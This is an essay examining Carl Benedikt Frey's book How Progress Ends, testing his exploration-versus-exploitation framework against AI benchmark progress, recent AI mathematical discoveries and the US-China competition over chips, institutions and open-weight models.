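# Carl Benedikt Frey on AI and the US-China technology race in How Progress Ends

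## Frey's framework: why inventing a technology and spreading it need different institutions

Carl Benedikt Frey is a Swedish economist at the University of Oxford, known for a 2013 paper with Michael Osborne that estimated 47% of American jobs were susceptible to computerization. His book *How Progress Ends* (2025) draws on about a thousand years of history to argue that progress stalls when a country's institutions don't change with technology. Frey sees both China and the United States heading for stagnation, China because the Communist Party is tightening its hold on the economy, and the United States because a few large firms hold a growing share of the market and the politically connected get favours.

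How firmly Frey means this is a little unclear. In Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, the journalist Bethany McLean suggested to him that both countries might be headed for a period of stagnation, and he said yes. On another podcast, SuperDataScience's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work*, he said he was "not predicting the end of progress necessarily". His verdict is probably best read as a warning about where the two countries are heading, without a date.

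*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025), an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, shows most clearly how the framework applies to AI. Frey thinks it is a mistake for a country to leave AI to a handful of national champions, meaning firms that a government favours so that they can compete abroad. Many observers have concluded that a country should do this, because AI has improved mainly through more computing power and more data. Frey's objection rests on a general argument about where new technology comes from.

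### Exploration and exploitation

Frey splits technological progress into two kinds of work. Exploration means trying many uncertain ideas, most of which fail, to find a new technology. Exploitation means refining, scaling and spreading one already known to work. He gives the example of writing a book, where the author first reads, talks to people and throws most ideas away, and then has to sit down alone and write.

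James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) is the classic statement of the distinction. Exploration includes search, risk taking, experimentation and play, while exploitation includes refinement, production, efficiency and execution. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same resources. March worried that exploitation tends to win because it brings results sooner and more reliably. An organization that learns from experience therefore does more of it, gets better at it, and explores less and less, which works well for a while but can ruin the organization later.

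March also built a small simulation that matters for Frey's argument. In it, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, and the organization has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. In each round, people's beliefs move toward the code, while the code moves toward the beliefs of people who are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false. The final beliefs are most accurate when the code updates quickly and people conform slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who still disagree with it.

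March wrote about organizations and noted that individuals and societies face the same trade-off, but he didn't develop a theory of nations from it. Frey does, by tying the trade-off to a country's distance from the technological frontier, the most advanced technology in use anywhere. A country behind the frontier can enjoy catch-up growth, which comes from adopting technology that others have already developed. For example, it can build many steel mills of a kind already proven elsewhere. A country at the frontier has nobody left to copy and must explore. Frey argues that centralized bureaucracies are good at catching up and decentralized systems are good at pushing the frontier outward. As the book puts it, "Innovation demands breaking rules, but efficient execution relies on following them," a line Gilder (2026) quotes in his review in *Freedom and the Future*.

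### Why it helps to have many funders

Frey explains the exploration half with a story he tells in nearly every interview. A Soviet aircraft engineer with a new design could ask the Red Army for money. If the army refused, he had perhaps two or three other places to try, and if they refused too, the idea went no further. In 1999 the American investment firm Bessemer Venture declined to invest in Google. AltaVista and Yahoo dominated search at the time, and nobody could have known whether Google would work until someone funded it. Other investors, including Sequoia, took the risk.

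A hypothetical example shows how much the number and independence of funders can matter. Suppose each funder independently has a 20% chance of backing a given good idea. With three funders, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. But if all twenty always make the same decision, the chance falls to 20%, the same as with one funder. If they split into four like-minded groups that decide independently, it is 59%.

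So the the variety of ideas that get funded matters as well as the number of funders, which is March's result in another setting. The Soviet engineer had few funders to approach, and they judged ideas by the same criteria. As Frey told SuperDataScience, an idea had a chance of funding only if it fitted the national priorities, so a second office was likely to refuse for the same reason as the first. A country with many funders can have the same problem if most of them think alike. Katalin Karikó, whose research underlies the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, struggled for decades to get money in the United States because most people who could have funded her thought the approach was futile.

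The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. If each funder has a 5% chance of backing a given bad idea, the chance that at least one will back it is 14% with three independent funders and 64% with twenty. A decentralized system wastes a lot of money, and Frey accepts this. He says in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that sustaining innovation takes openness and competition "even at the cost of short-term inefficiency".

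That justification for waste doesn't apply to exploitation, because everyone already knows what works. A central authority can also supervise this kind of work. Soviet planners could compare one truck factory with another and see which manager was slacking. In *Why progress stops*, Frey told the writer James Pethokoukis that this method fails when the product is new, because planners have nothing to compare it with.

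### Three things that Frey groups together

Frey's contrast between centralized and decentralized systems covers at least three things that can come apart.

Under state centralization, government offices decide who gets funding, who gets promoted and what the rules are. This was the Soviet engineer's problem. Under corporate concentration, a few firms control a market, and they can keep newcomers out or hold back products that would eat into their own sales. Frey's example is Kodak, which was at the forefront of digital cameras but held back for fear of undermining its existing business. Decisions can also be centralized within a firm, through hierarchy. In McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, Frey says that a factory won't produce much if everyone on the floor questions every procedure, and won't innovate if nobody questions anything. He told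 The Innovator that American and Scandinavian companies did better in the computer age because they let small teams lower down make decisions.

A strict hierarchy can exist in a very competitive market. Postwar Japan had powerful conglomerates but nothing like a Soviet planning ministry, and China's provinces ran their own economic experiments while the party kept control of promotions. The Soviet collapse is some evidence about states that control all the funding, but very little about whether a market with five big technology firms explores too little. Frey's comparison of China with the United States therefore needs separate evidence for each country.

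### The historical cases

The Soviet Union is Frey's starkest case. It sent delegations to Detroit to study mass production at Ford, copied what they saw, and grew quickly for several decades. By the 1970s mass production could add little further growth, and the oil shocks made things worse. The next source of growth was the computer. Nikita Khrushchev had tried to create a Soviet Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, and the country had plenty of scientists. But officials in Moscow directed the work there, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that were trying different things at once. By Frey's own dates, Soviet growth was in trouble well before the computer boom of the 1990s, so the failure to exploit computers looks more like a missed chance to recover than the cause of the slowdown.

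Japan is a better test in some respects, since it was a rich market economy. Japanese firms could own stakes in their suppliers, which American antitrust law discouraged, and they used these ties to coordinate production closely. By 1980 Japanese carworkers were 17% more productive than American ones. Frey cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that roughly two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes, while American firms concentrated on new products. Japan took Western inventions such as colour television and made them cheaper and more durable. Japan then missed computing's shift from hardware to software. The keiretsu, the conglomerates that had coordinated production, traded largely among themselves and left little room for new firms.

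American start-ups had that room, and Frey gives antitrust much of the credit. A government lawsuit pushed IBM to sell its software separately from its hardware, which opened a market for companies like Microsoft. The break-up of AT&T, the telephone monopoly, came shortly before the commercial internet, so no single company could decide what the network was for. Frey is much more confident about AT&T than about IBM, where he is less sure than his essay suggests. He conceded to Pethokoukis that people can debate how far the lawsuit forced IBM to sell software separately, and whether Microsoft needed it.

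Western Europe fits the pattern too. It grew fast after the war by adopting a backlog of American methods, which it had used up by the 1970s. French planners had set sensible targets while technology changed predictably, but they could no longer forecast well enough to direct investment.

Frey uses these reversals to argue against the usual explanations of why some countries are rich. A factor that stays the same can't, by itself, explain why growth starts and then stops. Soviet geography was the same in 1991 as in the 1950s. Soviet culture had changed slowly and, if anything, become more open as Western radio and television got through. The Soviet Union lacked secure private property in both the boom and the bust, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were arguably improving its institutions when the country fell apart.

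I think this reasoning is sound, but it rules out less than it might seem to. A fixed feature can still matter if the world changes around it, as in Frey's own theory, where Soviet institutions stayed much the same while the task changed. The reasoning also doesn't show that only the task changed. Frey mentions the oil shocks and the huge military burden too.

### How the framework stands up to its critics

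Gilder, an American investor and writer, doubts that there was much of a Soviet boom. He calls the growth data mostly "party claims and figments", and says that the output did not meet people's real needs. Frey grants part of this. He told Pethokoukis that most of the growth was in heavy industry and that people didn't necessarily see the benefits "in their pockets". His theory requires only that central planners could build steelworks and truck plants on a large scale, which they could do even while Soviet citizens lived badly. But if the production figures are badly wrong, the contrast between boom and bust shrinks, and Frey would have to rely on Japan and Western Europe, where the growth is not in dispute.

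Jewell, in *Book Review*, a piece for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, says that Frey's Google story comes close to myth-making, because Google rose with heavy backing from Sequoia and Kleiner Perkins and by buying competitors. But Frey's story is about investors. His point is that Sequoia said yes after Bessemer said no, and buying up rivals belongs to the scaling phase. The example's weakness is that Google is one survivor, and we can't tell from it how many good ideas American investors turned down unanimously.

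Jewell's stronger objection is Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which did pioneering work for decades inside a regulated monopoly. The economist Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host on the Chicago Booth podcast, points out that the book credits an antitrust settlement with AT&T for spreading the transistor, a Bell Labs invention. That partly answers the objection, but it reverses Frey's framework, because a monopoly invented the transistor and competition spread it. Frey could reply, as he told SuperDataScience, that what counts is how much autonomy people have to choose their collaborators. A monopoly can give its researchers that autonomy, so if he is right, market concentration is a less reliable sign of weak exploration than he usually implies.

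The most serious problem is timing. *No guide for the future*, a review from the Brussels think tank FEPS, asks how anyone could foresee when a country should change from one mode to the other, and finds Frey unclear about where we are today. An objection in Ben Waber's reader review, *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, leads to the same problem. Waber says the book credits cartels with Germany's fast industrial growth in the 1800s but blames them for slow American growth in the same century. Frey can reply that the same institution helps a country that is catching up and hurts one at the frontier. But the United States was still overtaking Britain for much of that time, so this reply works only if we know when the country reached the frontier.

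Frey does offer a signal. As a technology matures, each further improvement costs more and yields less, until an incumbent gets a better return from protecting itself against competition than from improving its product. At that point, he told SuperDataScience, growth needs something new. One could look for this shift in data on lobbying and productivity, but it would show up only after the incumbents had entrenched themselves. Frey's account of Japan also suggests how hard it is to judge a technology's phase at the time. Alfred Chandler, a leading business historian, expected the computer age to reward polished hardware and streamlined production, which would have favoured Japan. If Chandler couldn't tell which phase computing was in, a ministry probably couldn't either.

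The framework works better when applied to one technology at a time, because a country always has some industries that are maturing and others that have barely started. Frey told Chicago Booth that most industries shift from exploration to exploitation as they mature, and he thinks electric cars and solar power have largely done so. He was "less sure" about AI, because nobody yet knows whether its future lies with large language models or something else.

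## Whether progress in AI depends on new ideas or on scale

Frey's history applies to the AI race only if AI is still in its exploratory stage. If the approach is already settled and the remaining work is to build larger versions of it, AI is more like Soviet steel production, and his own framework would favour giving the job to a few well-funded organizations.

Supporters of national champions think that progress in AI depends on scale and that only a few companies can afford it. Frey calls this belief "seductive—and mistaken". In January 2026 he told Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, that the era of scaling was ending and that AI needed new ideas. These might come from small language models, symbolic AI (programs that work with explicit rules), or a mixture of symbolic AI and large language models.

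### The ARC test

Frey's main evidence is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up a skill it has never practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. Some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example "fill every closed shape with red". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old puzzles should help little. The puzzles aren't trivial for people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

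Frey points out that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5%. Program search, in which a computer tries many small programs until one reproduces the examples, had passed 20%.

These figures were already old when Frey published them in September 2025. ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs a yearly contest on the test, reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. But the results also gave Frey some support, because scores rose at about the same pace as in the main contest on a separate leaderboard where entrants could use the largest language models and about a thousand times as much computing power.

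ARC Prize has since released two harder versions of the test. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) report that AI has caught up with those too.

| Version | What the solver faces | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 33% (before the 2024 contest) | 55.5% (2024 contest) |
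| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games with no stated rules or goal | 0.51% (commercial models, March 2026) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in a small video game without explaining anything. The AI has to try actions, see what they do, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score compares how many actions the AI takes with how many a person needs when playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

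The 5% figure is therefore badly out of date, but there is a reason to discount the newer scores on the grid puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed a Google model using the test's colour code correctly although nobody had mentioned it, which suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. This matters less for ARC-AGI-3, which has a completely new format.

### What produced the gains

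The largest change in method was reasoning training. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, while a plain language model starts answering at once. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer. ARC Prize considers this as important an invention as the language model.

It also uses far more computing power. On one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (pieces of words), and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having it propose, check and revise its solutions, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. In these cases, the new idea was valuable because it gave developers a better way to use computing power.

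Other gains came without a new model, through changes to the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by building a better agent around it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it, and reached about 99% on the public games. This is close to the program search that Frey praised, except that a large language model writes the programs. His guess about a mixture of language models and symbolic AI looks good so far, but the mixture is built on the giants' models and hasn't replaced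 them.

The ARC contest resembles the many independent bets that Frey recommends. Entrants get about $50 of computing power for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25%, and Faisal counts 8,466 teams across the year's two competitions. Small teams can still find important improvements, at least on a problem that someone else has defined.

There is also evidence for scale. When Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's usual trend, the company credited more computing power and organizational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026. Models have also improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, where the best verified score was 7.78% in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by December without a special harness from its maker. Outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement came from computing power and how much from better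 training methods, because the companies keep most of the details secret.

Frey was right that making the models of 2024 bigger wouldn't have been enough. But that doesn't mean the new ideas come from outside the large companies. OpenAI was already one of the best-funded AI companies in the world when it released the first widely used reasoning model in 2024. Bell Labs poses the same difficulty for Frey's history.

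### Amateurs against Go programs

Frey often uses the board game Go as an example. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Frey told McKinsey that in 2023, however, human amateurs with standard laptops beat the best Go programs quite easily, using tactics that hadn't come up in the programs' training. He concludes that even a superhuman AI can fail when circumstances change, while people adapt from a few examples.

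The story is true, but it is weaker evidence of human ingenuity than Frey suggests. Researchers had trained a second program to find weaknesses in a leading Go engine, and a human player then learned from it how to beat the engine. A Go program also can only play Go. ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how today's general models cope with unfamiliar situations, and the best of them now learn about as efficiently as people do on that test. But ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent searching for blind spots, so the Go story is still a good warning about relying on AI when someone is trying to make it fail.

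### Galileo and original discovery

Frey uses a thought experiment to argue that language models default to "statistical consensus". A model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, would have placed the Earth at the centre of the universe because its training texts did. A model asked in 1900 whether humans would ever fly would have answered no, based on a long list of failed attempts and the fact that no bird heavier than about 30 pounds could get off the ground. Frey told McKinsey that leaps like Galileo's "still belong to humans".

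In October 2026, AI overturned a consensus of this kind. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is a basic logic problem that asks whether a long list of simple conditions can all be true at once. Many results in computer science relied on the hypothesis, so a model that only repeated the prevailing view would have defended it, but OpenAI's AI refuted it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

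A month later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so Frey could call the proof partly a human achievement. The 3-SAT algorithm is harder for Frey to explain. At least in mathematics and theoretical computer science, humans are no longer the only ones who make original leaps.

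Frey could narrow his claim, because both problems were precisely stated and a computer can check a proposed proof. Galileo, by contrast, needed a telescope to gather evidence that his opponents didn't have, and the Wright brothers had to build and test gliders. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team makes a similar distinction. The team says AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them, and it is designing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether AI can create new ideas. It would be unwise to rely much on this distinction, though, because ARC Prize still considered machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" science fiction in December 2025, ten months before the 3-SAT result.

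### Moravec's paradox

Frey's remaining example has held up better. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that things people find easy, such as walking a trail, are hard for machines, and vice versa. Frey adds that a model trained on the entire internet still lacks the bodily experience of a four-year-old. Mathematical proofs and video games don't test for that experience, but much invention requires someone to handle materials and see what happens.

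But Frey draws too strong a conclusion from the paradox. He says that until we can encode this bodily knowledge, centralized AI will trail the experiments that billions of people carry out every day. Yet AI isn't trailing in mathematics, which doesn't require a body. And robots may mainly lack data, in which case a rich company could solve the problem by collecting more. The paradox shows that AI is unfinished, but not that it needs new ideas more than scale.

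### How much of the premise survives

Frey told McKinsey that AI still needs its "separate-condenser moment". Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines and wasted most of their energy. Steam could drive trains and ships only after James Watt's separate condenser and several other inventions. Frey expects the equivalent for AI to need far less data and to cope better with change, but he admits he doesn't know what it will be.

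Reasoning training helped take models from failing grid puzzles to proving famous conjectures, so it has some claim to be that moment. It falls short by Frey's standard because it made AI more capable by using more computing power, while Watt's engine used less fuel. Some researchers are working on methods that need less computing power. The paper that won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 contest describes a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of what a large language model has. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same score after training a small model for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Neither model can do much besides such puzzles.

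The ARC scores, the Galileo argument and the general lesson that Frey drew from Go are now out of date. A weaker form of his premise that AI progress depends on new ideas still holds, because recent progress needed new methods as well as more computing power, and nobody can be confident that the current methods are the last ones. This distinguishes AI from an industry like steel, where planners could copy a proven design, but it doesn't show that scaling has ended.

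It also leaves open who should do the exploring. One company can now set thousands of AI agents to work on different ideas at once, which looks like decentralized search inside a single firm. One could reply from Frey's framework that agents running on the same model probably share its blind spots, like twenty funders who always make the same decision. That is plausible, but the 2026 discoveries don't settle it.

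### Automating old work and creating new industries

Frey also argues that very capable AI might not bring fast productivity growth. This argument depends much less on AI's limits. He was still making it in November 2026, in a MoneyWeek interview headlined "Don't expect AI to work miracles" (Partridge, 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*).

Frey told the World Economic Forum that if people had only automated existing work since 1800, we would have productive farms and cheap textiles but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers. He thinks most growth comes from new industries. If companies use AI only for automation, he expects modest productivity growth and few new jobs.

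Automation alone might disappoint. If, for example, AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 10% of all costs in an economy, the economy can produce the same things for 5% less. Spread over ten years, this adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, and then the effect ends unless AI takes over more tasks. A new industry can keep growing for decades because it gives people something new to buy and its products keep improving.

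*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) argues that economists mostly ask how far AI will raise productivity, and few ask what people will want the extra output for. Anthropic's scenarios for economic growth, which range from 2.4% to 15.4% a year, start from AI's effects on jobs. For comparison, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

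People also have to check what AI produces. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the time this takes the "verification tax", which must be subtracted from the time saved in producing a draft. He cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support workers about 14% more productive, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI. The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what AI does for programmers now. Frey's general point about verification is stronger. Alpöge and Claude's proof took little effort to verify because they wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but lawyers and doctors have no comparable way to check AI's work.

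Frey's best historical evidence is the computer. The internet connected the world's scientists and gave them easy access to its stored knowledge, yet productivity grew faster for only about a decade, mostly in the United States. He partly blames institutions for this limited gain. Universities reward publication, so academics used better tools to start more projects rather than go deeper into any of them. Similarly, a drug that AI discovers in a week must still go through clinical trials.

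The line between automation and new industries is less clear than Frey makes it. Watt's condenser made an existing job cheaper, and steam railways followed. When Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm, it both automated a researcher's work and produced a new idea. If AI can do this in many fields, the calculation above no longer applies, since each discovery can lead to others. How quickly productivity figures would reflect this depends on the trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval needed to turn a discovery into a product people can buy, and many of these steps still take as long as they did before.

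## Whether China can lead in AI under tighter party control

Five years before his book came out, Frey was already arguing that China wouldn't overtake the United States in AI. In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he compared worry about China with American worry about Japanese computers in the 1980s. He expected China, like Japan, to refine other countries' inventions but miss the next big one.

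Many people at the time thought that China would win because it had so much data. Frey replied that data usually help only with the problem they come from. Surveillance footage is useful for tracking people, but not for discovering drugs. He thought plentiful data could even be a disadvantage, because it could tie China to the wrong kind of AI. Similarly, electric cars looked more promising than petrol cars in the early twentieth century, until huge oil discoveries helped shift the advantage to petrol.

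Frey also pointed out that none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 came from China, and he described Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as copies of Facebook, Amazon and Google. That description has held up poorly, since Alibaba and Baidu later built some of China's leading language models.

Part of Frey's early argument was about culture. He thought a state that rewards obedience would get less creativity, and a year later he published the article *How Culture Gives the US an Innovation Edge Over China* (2021). *How Progress Ends* relies less on culture, and Frey's present case is mostly about how the Communist Party governs the economy.

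### How China grew, and what changed

According to Frey, Beijing didn't plan China's boom. In *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025), he writes that Deng Xiaoping visited Japan in 1978 and tried to copy its model, but infighting among officials got in the way. The breakthrough came a year later with special economic zones, first in Guangdong and later in Fujian, where local officials could try market rules and attract foreign money. Legend, the Beijing computer company now called Lenovo, moved much of its production and research south. When a local experiment worked, the central government spread it.

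The party kept control of promotions. Tens of thousands of local governments competed for investment, and officials who met their growth targets were promoted. This worked well because growth is easy to measure.

It works less well for innovation because, as Soviet planners found, there is nothing to compare a new product with. Officials therefore chase something they can count, such as patents, and Frey says this has led to a flood of low-value filings.

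Beijing has taken back much of the provinces' freedom. National industrial policy, in which the government builds up chosen industries, took off only around 2006, according to the Asian Century Institute's review of the book, *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026). Control tightened further under Xi Jinping, who became leader in 2012. Gilder, citing the book, reports that over 70% of private companies now have party cells, or internal party branches. The party has also bought "golden shares", small stakes that carry special powers, in companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Conglomerates that Beijing considers politically reliable now get preference for licences, credit and contracts.

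Frey told Pethokoukis that Beijing used to aim mainly for growth but now puts more weight on national security and "common prosperity", its slogan for reducing inequality. Private firms pursue profit and market share, so they are hard to mobilize for political ends. Beijing therefore relies more on state-owned companies, which Frey believes hold back innovation.

The timing is a problem for this account. Frey himself says that Chinese productivity growth turned negative after the financial crisis of 2007–9, several years before Xi took over. Frey could blame the national programmes that began in 2003 and 2006, but then party cells and golden shares would matter less than he suggests. He accepts that some slowdown is natural as a country catches up. The Asian Century Institute also mentions China's dependence on a fragile property sector that makes up a third of the economy, which could hurt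 growth under any system of government.

### DeepSeek and the cost of political ties

DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that shocked the AI industry in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Frey cites it as evidence that the most innovative firms lack strong political connections. He thinks such firms run into trouble once they succeed. The authorities may leave a firm alone while its work suits national goals, but the law gives it little protection if those goals change. The firm therefore has to put money and attention into political alliances instead of research.

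This is plausible, but Frey doesn't estimate how much harm tighter control does, and DeepSeek made its name under it. A review in the Lowy Institute's *The Broken China Dream* objects to the idea that Xi has crushed private business. Xi did crack down on entrepreneurs, but the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL are private and lead the world. Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, calls DeepSeek an island of excellence in a country whose politics limit what its innovators can do. That was easier to believe in February 2025 than it is now that several Chinese companies are building strong models.

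Frey accepts much of this in his 2025 essay. He says China does best in sectors where competition is fierce, and he includes AI among them. This fits his general theory, but it means his pessimism about the Chinese economy doesn't automatically apply to Chinese AI.

### Provincial competition in AI

Chinese provinces still compete hard, at least in AI, although Frey says that provincial experiments have withered. In *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (American Affairs, 2026), Gregory and Hammond describe how cities bid against each other for AI companies. Many offer vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays companies a bonus for releasing a model openly, and five times as much for a product that manufacturers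 can use.

Frey could answer that this differs from the competition that made China rich. In 1979, Guangdong was trying out rules that the rest of the country didn't have, whereas cities today mostly offer the same subsidies for an industry that Beijing has already chosen. Xi himself complained about this in July 2025, when he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Politics also shapes the subsidies. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips but only 30% on foreign ones, which gives companies a reason to choose Chinese chips even when foreign ones would suit their research better.

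But cities can copy one another's subsidies without the companies all pursuing the same research. Gregory and Hammond find more disagreement about the future of AI in China than in the United States. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese start-ups, want to reach human-level AI by scaling up language models. Other researchers think that AI must learn from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. A third group treats AI as a tool like electricity, where most of the benefit comes from finding uses for it. The central government hasn't settled on one approach and supports all of them to some extent. By Frey's standard, this disagreement is a good sign for exploration.

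### Censorship and talent

Luigi Zingales raised a different objection on the Chicago Booth podcast. The Soviet Union struggled to let in foreign science while keeping out foreign politics, because its censors couldn't easily tell an English scientific journal from a political pamphlet. Software can now tell them apart. Zingales suggested that China can block the 1% of ideas it dislikes and let the other 99% through. If so, a country could censor politics and still have free scientific inquiry.

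Frey said there was "something to that" and that access to information isn't the main bottleneck. Much of China's scientific output comes from researchers who studied abroad and returned, or from collaborations with foreigners. China will have a problem if these links weaken, and few foreign researchers want to move there. This is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2020, when he expected internet restrictions to hold back innovation.

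The evidence on talent is mixed. Guo and Xu (2026) say in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of the leading American AI teams, but that major international awards have rarely, if ever, gone to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. Awards often come years after the work, so they reveal little about Chinese laboratories today. American policy also matters, because some Chinese researchers will go home with what they know if the United States makes it harder for them to stay.

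### Green technology and the line between scaling and inventing

After Frey left the podcast, Bethany McLean brought up the economist Dani Rodrik, an earlier guest. She said Rodrik thinks China has made most of the breakthroughs in green energy through a massive state effort. She wondered whether exploitation turns into exploration if a country does enough of it.

Making a known kind of battery much cheaper is exploitation by Frey's definitions. But exploitation is hard to separate from invention. A company that makes millions of batteries learns things about materials and design that a laboratory might never discover, and a cheap enough battery makes new products possible. If this happens often, a country that is excellent at scaling will also invent a lot, and Frey's forecast for China is too pessimistic.

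Frey credits competition for China's success in solar power and electric cars, where so many Chinese firms competed that prices collapsed and Beijing tried to stop the price-cutting. He and Rodrik may both be right, since the state provided the money and private firms competed for customers. Centralized funding can evidently coexist with fierce competition, so the growth of central programmes doesn't by itself show that Chinese industry has stopped exploring new approaches.

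### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days later open-weight models reach the same scores as closed models. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Kimi came even closer to the top when it appeared in October. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

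The size of the gap depends on what one measures. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer delay in cybersecurity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model, whereas newer Chinese models can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. These comparisons leave out models that American companies haven't released, such as the internal Claude model that found the 3-SAT algorithm.

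How China got so close is disputed. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. After the Americans strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released little of note for about two months, which made some people suspect the accusation was true. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro despite those defences. Moonshot attributes the progress of its previous model, K3, to new designs for the network and the way it trains. One release doesn't rule out that copying helped, but if Moonshot's account is right, its engineers are doing some exploration of their own.

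### Chips or institutions

China also has far fewer advanced chips. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, and they blame export controls and a lack of funding. Guizhou province, one of China's main centres for AI computing, has about as much capacity as 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Gregory and Hammond, that is roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

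The chip shortage could explain why China leads in batteries and solar power but not in AI, even though the same party governs all three industries. Frey's explanation is that batteries and solar power are mature and AI isn't. Comparing the industries therefore can't show which explanation is right.

In Frey's theory, China is behind in AI because a country that mostly adopts other people's methods has to wait until someone invents them. How long the delay lasts seems to depend more on chips than on institutions. Frey thinks centralized systems are good at copying, so party control shouldn't slow down a follower much. A shortage of chips would slow it down more, because even a laboratory that knows exactly what to do needs computing power.

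The two explanations also overlap. Guo and Xu argue that party control holds down household incomes and therefore demand, which leaves AI companies with less revenue to spend on computing. But Washington imposed the export controls, and they would restrict a democratic China just as much. If Frey accepted that chips explain most of the gap, he would have to concede that scale matters more in AI than he says. His explanation will look much stronger if Chinese companies get enough chips and still wait for American ideas.

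### A close follower or a falling one

Frey's framework allows for two futures. In one, China stays a few months behind the leader indefinitely but improves just as fast, so it wouldn't be stagnating in any ordinary sense. In the other, party control gradually weakens China's companies and the gap grows.

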